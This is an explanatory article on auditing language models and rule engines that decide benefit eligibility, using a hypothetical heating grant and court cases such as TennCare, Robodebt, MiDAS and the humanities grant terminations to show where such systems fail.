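# Auditing language models that decide eligibility from free text

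## What these systems do and what an audit must establish

A language model is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a user's input. Public agencies, hospitals and companies have begun to use these models to check people's applications and letters against written rules about who qualifies. The model's output states whether the person meets those rules.

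An audit must establish that the system picks up the right facts, that it combines the conditions as the rules require, that people with the same relevant facts get the same result, and that the reasons given to an applicant would hold in law. Few eligibility rules involve hard arithmetic, but errors are difficult to detect because a wrong decision usually looks as tidy as a right one, and the system can make a mistake and still reach the right decision.

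### A heating grant and one applicant

A hypothetical heating grant serves as an example. Applicants must be 65 or over or hold a disability certificate. They must also have either an income of at most $1,800 a month or medical costs above $300 a month. Applicants with savings above $10,000 cannot qualify through medical costs but can still qualify through income. Only the applicant's own income counts.

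Maria writes in her application that she is 62, holds a disability certificate, earns $1,950 a month, pays $340 a month for medicines and has $4,000 saved. She also mentions a daughter who earns $2,400 a month.

An attribute is a fact about the applicant that a rule depends on, such as age or monthly income. A criterion is a single test on an attribute. The grant has five of them:

| Criterion | Attribute | Test | Maria | Met? |
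|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Age | 65 or over | 62 | No |
| C2 | Disability certificate | Holds one | Holds one | Yes |
| C3 | Monthly income | At most $1,800 | $1,950 | No |
| C4 | Monthly medical costs | Above $300 | $340 | Yes |
| C5 | Savings | Above $10,000 | $4,000 | No |

Written as a formula, the rule is:

(C1 or C2) and (C3 or (C4 and not C5))

Maria qualifies because she passes both brackets. Her certificate satisfies the first. She fails the income test, but she still passes the second because her medical costs are high enough and her savings are too low to rule out that route.

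Getting from her letter to that answer takes two steps. Extraction is reading the attributes out of free text. Composition is combining the results of the criteria into a decision, using "and", "or", "not" and "unless". An error in either step can cause a false denial, which rejects someone who meets the rules, or a false approval, which accepts someone who does not.

Suppose the system misses the sentence about the medicines. C4 fails, so the second bracket fails too, and Maria is wrongly denied. Suppose instead that it finds the medicines but takes the daughter's $2,400 as Maria's income. This misreading is in one sense worse, since it confuses two people, but the decision doesn't change. Maria's actual income of $1,950 is also over the limit, and she still qualifies on medical costs. The same mistake would deny the grant to her neighbor, who earns $1,700, has no medical costs and also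 mentions a well-paid daughter. An auditor who counts only correct decisions would record Maria's case as a success and miss the error that would affect her neighbor.

Now suppose the system reads every fact correctly but denies eligibility because $1,950 is more than $1,800. It has treated the failed income test as final, although the rule offers another way to qualify. This is a composition error. From the outside it looks the same as the case of the missed medicines, since both end in a denial, quite possibly with the same sentence about income being too high. But fixing it requires better handling of the rule, whereas catching the missed medicines requires better reading.

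False approvals arise in the same two ways. If Maria had $12,000 saved, she would not qualify, but a system that overlooked either the savings figure or the "unless" clause would approve her anyway.

### Three ways to build the system

In the simplest design, the agency gives the model the rules and the letter together and takes its answer as the decision. The model does both extraction and composition, so the auditor has to test each separately, because the answer alone does not show which one failed. If the model still rejects Maria when it receives her five attributes as a list and has nothing to extract, the fault lies in composition. The auditor also has to run the same letter more than once, because a language model can give different answers to identical input, and repeat the tests when the vendor replaces the model or the agency rewrites the model's instructions.

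In another design, the model only extracts facts from the text into a form (age, certificate, income, medical costs, savings), and a rule engine decides eligibility. A rule engine is ordinary software that applies coded rules and always gives the same result for the same facts. A programmer may still have coded a rule wrongly, but anyone who can read the code can find the error, and it affects all applicants with the same facts in the same way. Most of the auditor's work is therefore to check the extraction and the form that passes the facts to the engine. Blank fields need particular attention. If the model finds no medical costs in Maria's letter and leaves the field empty, the engine may treat the blank as zero and deny her, or it may send the file to a caseworker, depending on a choice that someone made, perhaps without noticing.

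A model can also do all its work before anyone applies. It drafts the rule code from the statute or the policy manual, and from then on caseworkers or applicants type in the facts. Here the auditor must check the code against the written rules, before launch and after every amendment, and must check the facts people enter as in any other office. One slip reaches everybody it applies to. A model might, for example, write the savings test so that it cancels both routes:

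(C1 or C2) and (C3 or C4) and not C5

That version denies a 70-year-old with an income of $1,500 and savings of $12,000, who qualifies on income and whose savings should not matter. It gives the right answer for Maria, so testing the code on her case alone would not reveal the error.

### What the AI does in the food assistance cases

The American state systems that drew attention in 2026 do less than any of these designs, at least as officials describe them. They check a case that a caseworker is handling and flag it for closer review. Most concern the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food assistance program formerly called food stamps, which reaches roughly 36 million people.

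Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), uses AI alongside rules-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the department's case reader runs on Google Vertex AI. Vertex AI supports both generative AI and other machine learning models, so its use does not establish whether a language model reads the case file. A separate character recognition tool scans documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures, which staff can verify afterwards. This is extraction in the terms used above, done with an older technology. The department has consistently said that its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

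It is less clear which cases MiCARA is meant to find. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that the tool would target the cases most likely to contain payment errors and also the ones "most likely for fraud". Those are different targets. The U.S. Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, explains in *SNAP Quality Control* that payment errors are largely unintentional and that error rates are not fraud rates.

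The tool has also found little. Over three months it made 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, less than $9 per review. Blake noted that Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that sum was real. ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter of July 30, requests the records an auditor would want first. These include the test results the state required of the tool, its error rates for applicants with limited English, and any document showing whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

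Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. SAS reported that the product helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. The state has said that no erroneous denials or delays resulted. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. This kind of risk scoring does not need a language model, since ordinary statistics on structured records can produce a score.

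Accounts of Florida's plan differ on what the system would do. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes a budget item for an AI system that checks a person's SNAP eligibility. Blake describes $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate, and quotes seven members of Congress who objected to using AI "to identify SNAP errors". A system that checks eligibility could use any of the three designs, while one that looks for errors in cases already on file is closer to Michigan's, so an auditor would have to start from the contract.

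Other uses are less directly involved in the eligibility decision. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they open an unemployment claim. Government Executive (2026) reported on a tool that answers caseworkers' policy questions in plain language, cites its sources, and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworkers.

Some software in SNAP does act without a caseworker, but it is much simpler. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA memo to state agencies, lists examples the department had already acknowledged. A bot in Georgia fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a state employee then reviews and renews the case. Illinois lets a bot process a household's periodic report by itself when nothing has changed. Texas compares its files with death records, and when the member of a one-person household matches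 perfectly, a bot updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. All three bots follow fixed rules. In Texas, a living person whom the records wrongly list as dead would get a false denial without any AI involved.

The department set stricter requirements for AI. States must get its approval before they use machine learning, or software that flags records for review beyond the standard process. They must also describe how they will audit the technology's individual actions when someone appeals, and how they will monitor its accuracy. The ACLU of Michigan wants to know, among other things, whether Michigan went through these steps.

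Federal requirements about merit system personnel in the certification of SNAP cases are another safeguard under review. These personnel are civil servants whom a state hires and promotes on merit. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which other personnel take certification actions. The memo does not mention AI, but it loosens one of the rules that tie the decision to a particular kind of human official.

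An audit needs different tests for a tool that flags cases than for one that decides them. For a flagging tool, it should first count wrong flags and missed errors, then examine what happens after a flag. A flag can lead to a request for more documents, and an eligible applicant who misses the letter or cannot get the papers in time may lose the benefit even though no machine made the decision. Caseworkers may also come to defer to the flags. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that human reviewers need to know the limits of these systems for that reason. She was speaking in a state whose earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

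Much of the recent press coverage draws on a single investigation, "As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help," which CalMatters reporter Rebecca Plevin wrote for the news outlet Proof News and discussed on November 30 in Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Blake credits it for the Michigan totals and for most of the details on Nevada and West Virginia. The investigation's figures of $150,000 for Michigan and $130,000 for Nevada come from interested parties, Knezek and the vendor respectively. The same figure appearing in several outlets is therefore not independent confirmation. States Newsroom reported separately, covering Knezek's testimony in March and questioning the department itself, months before the Proof News story came out.

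### The penalty behind the purchases

Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 makes states pay a share if their payment error rate, roughly the proportion of benefit dollars paid in the wrong amount, reaches 6%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*, a state pays 5% of benefit costs if its rate is at least 6% but under 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. Cost-sharing is due to begin on October 1, 2027, or later for some states with very high error rates. The farm bill would delay the start.

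USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, which would put a single state in the top band. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, counted ten states below 6% and 36 that may have to start paying in fiscal year 2028. Nevada's rate was 6.22%, the 11th-lowest in the country. Missing the 6% threshold by about a fifth of a percentage point would cost the state around $44 million a year, a state official told The Nevada Independent, so spending $1 million on software is a small risk by comparison.

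The error rate counts underpayments and overpayments, including those from false approvals, but it omits false denials, in which the state turns away an eligible family. This omission affects what an audit should look for. The ACLU of Michigan argues that the omission gives states a reason to err on the side of denial, and that an AI tool bought under this pressure may have the same bias.

*State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) shows from the error-rate formula that overpaying a household raises a state's rate less than underpaying it by the same amount. A state gains from enrolling any household whose expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. By this logic, states have an incentive to exclude households whose circumstances are easy to get wrong, such as those with irregular pay or several sources of income, but not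 applicants in general. Corinth also found no association between the strength of a state's incentive and how far its caseload fell. This is some evidence against the idea that the penalty is driving people off the rolls, but the comparison could miss a reaction that all states shared. It also covers only total caseloads, so it doesn't show what any particular tool does to the people it flags.

### Medicaid from January 2027

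Language models come closer to the eligibility decision itself in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Under the same act, adults who gained coverage through the Affordable Care Act must complete qualifying work activities or show that they are exempt, and states must check eligibility at least twice a year. Millions of people in 44 state programs face a new eligibility check by January 2027. Six agencies have committed to AI tools for this work and 21 more are considering them, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, which summarizes an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy.

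Mello and Nagireddy recommend something close to the design in which the model only extracts facts. They write that language models are good at pulling specific facts out of messy text, such as a scanned pay stub or a clinician's handwritten notes, and that uncertain cases can go to a person. They think approvals could be automated at scale, which would free staff for harder cases. They also expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose whether to guard first against wrongly removing people or against keeping ineligible people enrolled and risking federal enforcement.

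They are more wary of the exemption for "medical frailty", which depends on whether a condition "significantly impairs" a person's ability to work. Every criterion in Maria's grant is a number or a certificate, so the facts settle whether it is met. In a frailty case, two careful reviewers can have every fact right and still disagree about whether the criterion is met, so an auditor has no agreed correct answer to check the system's decision against.

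## What courts have found wrong with automated eligibility decisions

Courts were ruling on automated benefits systems well before agencies could buy language models. Most of these cases involved ordinary software that applied fixed rules to structured records, and its faults were like those in Maria's case. The software used the wrong facts or applied a rule that nobody had examined properly, and nobody could tell this from the letter that followed. An accuracy test can find such faults, but we need the judgments to know which of them break the law and on what grounds.

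### Due process and benefits

In the United States, most of these challenges rest on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as property for this purpose. Someone who meets the statute's conditions has a legal claim to the money, so the state must tell her why it intends to stop paying and let her contest the reasons before it stops.

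*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the amount of procedure depend on what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. The Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. A court might want to see an audit partly because it can measure how likely a mistake is.

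The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Michigan and two other states, requires four elements in a notice. If Maria already had the heating grant and the agency meant to end it, the agency would have to tell her what it was going to do, why her status had changed, which specific provision required the change, and how she could appeal.

Due process protection is less certain for first-time applicants. The Supreme Court has never squarely held that they have a property interest in benefits they do not yet receive, although the Sixth Circuit applied *Goldberg* to Medicaid applicants in 2004. Due process requires an adequate procedure but does not guarantee a correct decision. Plaintiffs often add claims under the benefits statute or disability law.

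### Facts lost on the way into the system: Tennessee

In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, thirty-five children and adults sued the director of TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, on behalf of nearly everyone the program had removed since March 2019. After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee issued a 116-page *Memorandum Opinion* on August 26, 2024, which traces errors person by person.

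TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. To decide who qualifies, it uses the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the consulting firm Deloitte designed and built. TEDS is a rule engine that draws on data from state and federal agencies and can decide a case overnight with no human involved.

Tennessee has more than 40 eligibility categories, and a person needs to fit only one, just as a heating grant applicant needs to meet only one of the two financial routes. Software that leaves out one category will therefore deny people who qualify only through it, even if it applies every other test correctly. Several categories protect people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. One is for "disabled adult children", who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI when they began to draw Social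 Security on a parent's record or when those payments rose. TennCare must ignore that Social Security income when it tests their eligibility. For another category, known as Pickle after the amendment that created it, TennCare must ignore only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

When TennCare moved Michael Hill's record into TEDS in January 2019, the conversion put him in the Pickle category instead of the disabled adult child category. TEDS excluded too little of his income, found him over the limit and began to end his coverage. His income was in fact over the Pickle limit. His sister appealed by phone in May 2019. TennCare cut off his coverage while the appeal was pending, restored it after his lawyers called, and put him in the right category in April 2020. The same conversion also put Kerry Vaughn's record in the wrong category.

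DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family in the old system, and TennCare merged the two households. Its letters to her then went to the wrong address. When she did not reply, TEDS terminated coverage for Davis and her five children, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare could not identify others it had put in the wrong household. It relied on people to appeal or apply again, which is hard for someone whose mail goes to the wrong address.

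TEDS, TennCare's eligibility system, also had missing or late data. TennCare did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for certain widows and widowers until April 2023. TEDS failed to recognize that Carlissa Caudill and Johnny Walker were receiving SSI, which alone entitles a person to TennCare. Caudill, who had stage 4 lung disease, went two months without coverage and put off care. William Monroe appeared to have too much income because TEDS still depended on the old system for federal data, which the old system supplied once a month. When a baby named Elijah Love joined the program, TEDS loaded his home address but not his separate mailing address, so the notice about his coverage went to the wrong place.

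At least one identified error was in the rules themselves. TEDS should have automatically given children transitional coverage when their parents received it, but a defect prevented this. Samantha Turner, her husband and their baby had coverage, while their two older children did not.

Patrick Guyton's case comes closest to the work agencies now want language models to do. A TennCare employee did not find his marker in the usual place and concluded that he belonged in another category. The questionnaire TennCare sent had no question about the disability program he was enrolled in, so his mother, on a call center worker's advice, wrote it in the margin and faxed supporting documents. TennCare sent a termination notice anyway. A language model might well have read the note in the margin, but it could not have passed that information to the rule engine unless the form used to do so had a field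 for the program.

TennCare argued that TEDS checks every category by design, and that the mistakes came from inaccurate data, worker error or other defects. In effect, it blamed wrong facts rather than wrong composition. That distinction is useful for repairs, but it gave the state no defense, because Crenshaw held TennCare responsible for the errors of both its software and its staff. He held that TennCare had failed to consider all the categories before ending coverage. He also held that it had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the neglected categories were for disabled people and TennCare had been slow to repair defects it knew about.

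TEDS also assembled the termination letters by adding set sentences to a template whenever a condition was met. Each letter included the sentence "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage". This was untrue for people such as Hill and Caudill, and Crenshaw found the letters misleading. Until December 2022, the only legal authority cited in the letters was a 95-page chapter of regulations. More than 179,000 people received letters with that citation. TennCare's director of member services admitted that federal law required a specific citation and testified that other system changes had seemed more critical. The state argued that the plain-English explanation in the letters made up for the lack of a specific citation. Crenshaw held that a reason and a citation are separate requirements, and that the letters violated both the Medicaid Act and due process.

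The judge found further due process violations because TennCare left two of its policies out of the letters. It would excuse a late appeal for good cause, and it would reconsider a case if the missing papers arrived within 90 days.

TennCare also screened appeals, closing them without a hearing if its lawyers saw no "valid factual dispute." When a call center worker asked Turner why she was appealing, she replied, "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible," and pointed out that the rest of the family had coverage. Her answer accurately described the defect in TEDS, but TennCare closed both children's appeals after the family missed a deadline to explain the mistake further. The judge held that the screening, as TennCare applied it, violated the Medicaid Act and due process.

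Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and redeterminations, and it resolved 74,629 of them, about 84%, in the person's favor without a hearing. That figure is not an error rate, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who loses coverage, and some may have won by sending a document that was missing the first time. Another 5,767 appeals ended with no hearing, no favorable resolution and no withdrawal.

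The plaintiffs lost on some points. They offered no argument that a letter must explain why the person fails each of the 40-odd categories, so the court ruled against them on that, and they lost on hearing deadlines because of a federal waiver. On disability accommodations, the court considered only whether TennCare had any system at all, and the judge found that it did, "even if in name only". He also excluded the plaintiffs' expert on disability access, partly because the expert had not drawn a random sample of case files and seemed to have relied on sources the plaintiffs picked. An auditor who collects only striking failures risks having their evidence excluded for similar reasons.

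Judge Crenshaw ordered mediation before ruling on a remedy, which was still undecided when Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* appeared in September 2024. The plaintiffs' lawyers explain in Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* that the court would hold a hearing on relief if mediation failed, and that appeals might follow. Tennessee was not the only state with problems. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) uses state audits, court documents and interviews to describe faulty notices and misdirected mail from eligibility systems that Deloitte runs.

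Comparing converted records with the old system and with Social Security's files would probably have revealed the wrong categories, and a search for case numbers shared by unrelated families would have found the Davis household. An auditor could also have sent one invented applicant for each category through the real data feeds. Typing the applicants' facts straight into the rules would have missed most of the errors, since the rules often worked on the facts they received. The enrollees TennCare pointed to in every category show only that TEDS could find some of the people who belonged there.

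A single accuracy figure would not have helped much either. The judge acknowledged that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. About 80% of enrollees are children, pregnant women or parents in categories that use a different income calculation, so a modest random sample would have contained few people from the small categories where the worst failures occurred.

### Income worked out from averages: Australia

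Australia's Robodebt scheme derived false facts from accurate annual figures. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further information, the agency spread the income in the tax records evenly over the period. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so this could produce a debt that the person did not owe.

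If someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing while on benefits for the other half, her annual income is A$20,800. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$800 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$800 of income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court to challenge a debt calculated from averaged income. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded, and the court declared by consent that the demand for repayment was not valid. The demand was invalid because social security law allowed recovery only of a debt that existed, and averaged income alone was not evidence of one. Because both sides consented to the orders, they contain no long reasoning on disputed points, and nobody appealed them.

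In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over Australia's Robodebt scheme, and recorded that the government had asserted at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme found that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began. It recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

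Recalculating a few dozen debts from payslips would have exposed the fault. The code did the division correctly, so testing the code alone would have found nothing. A model reading Maria's letter could make the same mistake. If she wrote that she earned $23,400 last year and the model entered $1,950 as her monthly income, it would be assuming, as Robodebt did, that she earned the money evenly across the year. Nobody looking at the completed form could tell that she had never stated the monthly figure.

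### Automated findings of fraud: Michigan

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, compared the result with the weekly claims, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

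In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against agency officials proceed. It held that the facts the plaintiffs alleged, if true, would violate a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property. The court ruled before any trial and did not determine how often MiDAS was wrong.

In the state court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the agency argued that the claims came too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time to sue ran from the seizure of money, not from the earlier fraud notice. In 2022 it held, four to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violating the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

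According to the agency, an early review of about 22,000 findings made by the software alone showed that 93% were wrong. A later review showed that 44% of findings were wrong even when staff had taken some part, so their involvement helped but fell far short of fixing the problem.

Fraud requires an intent to mislead, which neither a wage record nor an unanswered questionnaire establishes. Before launch, an auditor could have tested MiDAS on the records of honest people with irregular pay, including some who never opened the questionnaire, and counted how many it accused. Checking a random sample of findings by hand before any letters went out would have been slower, but the error rate was so high that even 20 files would have been enough to reveal the problem.

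### A rule applied as written: England

A system can also apply its rule correctly and produce an absurd result. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, depends on what a person earns in each monthly assessment period. The software takes the dates and amounts of wage payments from employers' reports to the tax authority.

Consider a mother who is paid on the last working day of each month and whose assessment period starts on the last calendar day. In 2019 her October pay arrived on Thursday, October 31, the first day of a period that ran to November 29. November 30 was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday, November 29, inside the same period. The software counted two months' wages and cut her benefit. The next period, from November 30 to December 30, contained no payday, so her benefit rose sharply. Parents may earn a certain amount each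 month before the benefit shrinks, but she couldn't use that allowance in the period when she had no wages.

Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers went to court over this pattern. The High Court ruled in January 2019 that the department had misread its own regulations, which would make the problem a coding error. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected that reading but still ruled for the mothers. It held that the software did what the regulations required, but that the minister had acted irrationally, in the public law sense, by refusing to fix a known problem that recurred predictably for people who could do nothing about it. The department did not appeal further, and from November 2020 amended regulations let it move a monthly wage into a different period.

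An auditor who tested the Universal Credit code against answers worked out from the regulations would have passed it. Running a steady monthly wage through several years of real calendars and asking why the benefit rose and fell would have exposed the problem. The auditor would then have needed to report it to someone with the power to change the rule.

### A formula and a change of rules: Idaho and Arkansas

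Idaho used a statistical formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid. When many budgets fell, recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The early rulings concerned how the state notified recipients. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld an injunction because the state's letters probably did not explain well enough why a recipient's budget had fallen.

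The district court reviewed the formula itself in 2016. The state had fitted it to past records, discarding a large share of them as incomplete or unreliable. Judge Lynn Winmill held that the resulting budgets were too arbitrary to satisfy due process and that the state had to test the tool regularly. A settlement approved in 2017 committed Idaho to developing a replacement. The state would have found the weakness if it had compared the formula's predictions with the actual care costs of people whose records were not used to build it, or if it had counted the discarded records.

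*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) also concerned care at home, but the court decided it on a narrower ground. Nurses had used their own judgment to set each disabled person's hours of care. From 2016 an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours, and many lost care. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system because the plaintiffs were likely to show that the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new method, as the state's Administrative Procedure Act requires. A trial judge made the order permanent in 2018, and neither ruling depended on whether the algorithm was accurate.

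The software did contain errors. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that it had mishandled cerebral palsy, which reduced care hours for many people with the condition. An auditor would have found that mistake by running the algorithm's published specification and the vendor's code on the same assessments and comparing the results. To find the legal fault, the auditor would have needed to check when the agency adopted each rule the system applied, and by what procedure.

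The same check is worth applying to a language model's instructions, although no court in these cases did so. If an agency instructs its model to treat medical costs as zero unless the applicant attaches receipts, it has arguably added a condition to Maria's grant. That condition could lead to as many denials as a published rule, and applicants would have no way to know about it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

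One ruling centered on a language model. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) decided two lawsuits over the termination of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. Scholars, writers and research institutions already held the grants, which were worth over $100 million.

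Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, chose which grants to terminate. In depositions, two of them admitted using ChatGPT to look for grants related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They gave it short descriptions of the grants and asked for a yes or no. Judge McMahon noted that they did not define DEI for it, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, which reprints a Washington Post report.

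McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials had singled out grants for the viewpoint they associated with them, and that they also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. She further held that DOGE had no authority to make the decisions. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* explains that DOGE staff had in effect controlled the decisions and overridden the agency's leaders, although Congress had given them no such power. The ruling did not rest on a measured error rate, so the terminations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had sorted every grant exactly as the staff wished.

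McMahon certified a class of the affected grantees, permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the notices. Other courts may find her decision persuasive but do not have to follow it, because it comes from a trial court.

The missing definition is still a serious fault for an auditor. "Related in any way to DEI" is as open to disagreement as medical frailty, and it has no basis in statute. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether a history of a segregated school district counts. Two simple tests would have exposed the problem. One is to have several people label the same descriptions independently and measure how often they agree. The other is to run the descriptions through the model under two or three reasonable definitions and count how many answers change. If many do, the outcomes depend on the wording, and someone with legal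 authority has to choose it.

### What the cases require of an audit

An audit that started from a clean list of facts and stopped at the decision would have missed most of these failures. In Tennessee, Australia and Michigan, much of the harm arose before the system applied any rule, when it lost a fact or inferred one. The harm continued after the decision, through letters that misdescribed what the agency had considered and appeals that did not resolve the problem. An auditor therefore has to trace each case from what the applicant sent through to the hearing. The system should record whether each fact was stated by the applicant, supplied by another agency or inferred by the software. It should also record which routes to eligibility it checked for each decision, because otherwise nobody can verify a letter stating that the agency considered everything.

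The auditor also needs the legal source of every condition, including those in a model's instructions. This work requires no statistics, and in Arkansas and in the humanities case it would have mattered more than any accuracy test.

The judgments are less helpful on how accurate a system must be, because none of them sets an acceptable rate of false denials. Michigan's 93% error rate seems clearly too high, but an agency whose model wrongly denies 2% of eligible applicants cannot determine from these rulings whether that rate is lawful. Under *Mathews*, a court would weigh the risk of error against the cost of reducing it, and the answer could differ between a heating grant and a person's only health insurance.

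Applying the benefits cases to language models is an inference, and it is stronger on some points than on others. Crenshaw's refusal to let TennCare blame its software should carry over easily, because it rests on the state's responsibility for its own decisions and not on how the software works. The four elements of a notice should carry over easily too. However, a model could meet the citation requirement in form by naming a specific regulation and still name the wrong one, a fault that the 95-page citation could hardly have had. These American cases did not address whether a fluent explanation is adequate if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, though European rulings on explanation come closer to doing so.

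A language model's errors may also be harder to prove. The errors in TEDS and Robodebt came largely from fixed defects that affected everyone in the same position, which helped plaintiffs to sue as a group and judges to speak of a systemic failure. A language model might misread Maria's letter but read her neighbor's correctly, or misread Maria's letter on one run and not the next. Their lawyers would have trouble pointing to a common defect unless the agency had kept the letters, the model version and the output for each run.

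## Turning the eligibility rules into an answer key

To tell whether a decision is wrong, an auditor needs to know the right one. An answer key contains the eligibility rules, written as an exact formula, and the correct result for each test case. The key should come from the law rather than from past decisions or a second language model, since both may share the faults the audit is looking for. Past decisions contain old mistakes. TennCare's records, for example, had Michael Hill in the wrong category, so an auditor who graded a new system against them would have marked the correct category as an error. A second language model may misread a rule in the same way as the model being audited.

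Some published tests have no separate answer key. Ratna, Weeks and colleagues (2024), in *A Methodology for Using Large Language Models to Create User-Friendly Applications*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn web pages about Medicaid in three states into computer programs. They scored each program by how long one of them needed to make it work. A program got two points if it needed no changes, one if it took under three minutes to fix, and zero if it took longer. A working program had to match the rules on the web pages, but the same person judged the match. If a page left out an eligibility category, the program would have left it out too and could still have earned full marks.

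### Building the key for the heating grant

The auditor starts by collecting the rules in force on the date of the decision, which are rarely all in one document. A statute may leave the income limits to an annual notice, and a clause at the end of an amending act may protect people who already receive the benefit. Official manuals can also be out of date. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) found that Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still gave the conditions for a program that the state had ended in August 2019. The auditor should record the source of each criterion and when that source was in force.

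The auditor next lists the attributes with their units. "Monthly income" is too vague for a formula because it could mean income before or after tax, and last month's pay or an average over several months. The heating grant's rules, as given so far, don't specify either point, so the auditor has to ask the agency. The list must also give the date used to assess each fact, since an applicant may turn 65 between applying and getting a decision.

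Each criterion becomes an exact test. "At most $1,800" includes $1,800, while "above $300" excludes $300. Programmers easily confuse inclusive and exclusive limits, so the test cases should include amounts at each limit and a dollar on either side.

Joining the criteria is harder, because an English sentence can leave unclear which ones group together. Suppose a leaflet said that applicants must "be 65 or over or hold a disability certificate and have a monthly income of at most $1,800". A 70-year-old with $3,000 a month qualifies if the income test applies only to certificate holders, but fails if it applies to everyone. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) cites a two-sentence legal provision in which a scholar counted 48 possible readings of this kind.

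Finally, a lawyer or an experienced caseworker decides a set of test cases from the written rules, without seeing the formula's answers. Where the two disagree, the formula may be wrong, the person may have made a mistake, or the rule may be unclear. All three problems are worth finding before anyone tests the model.

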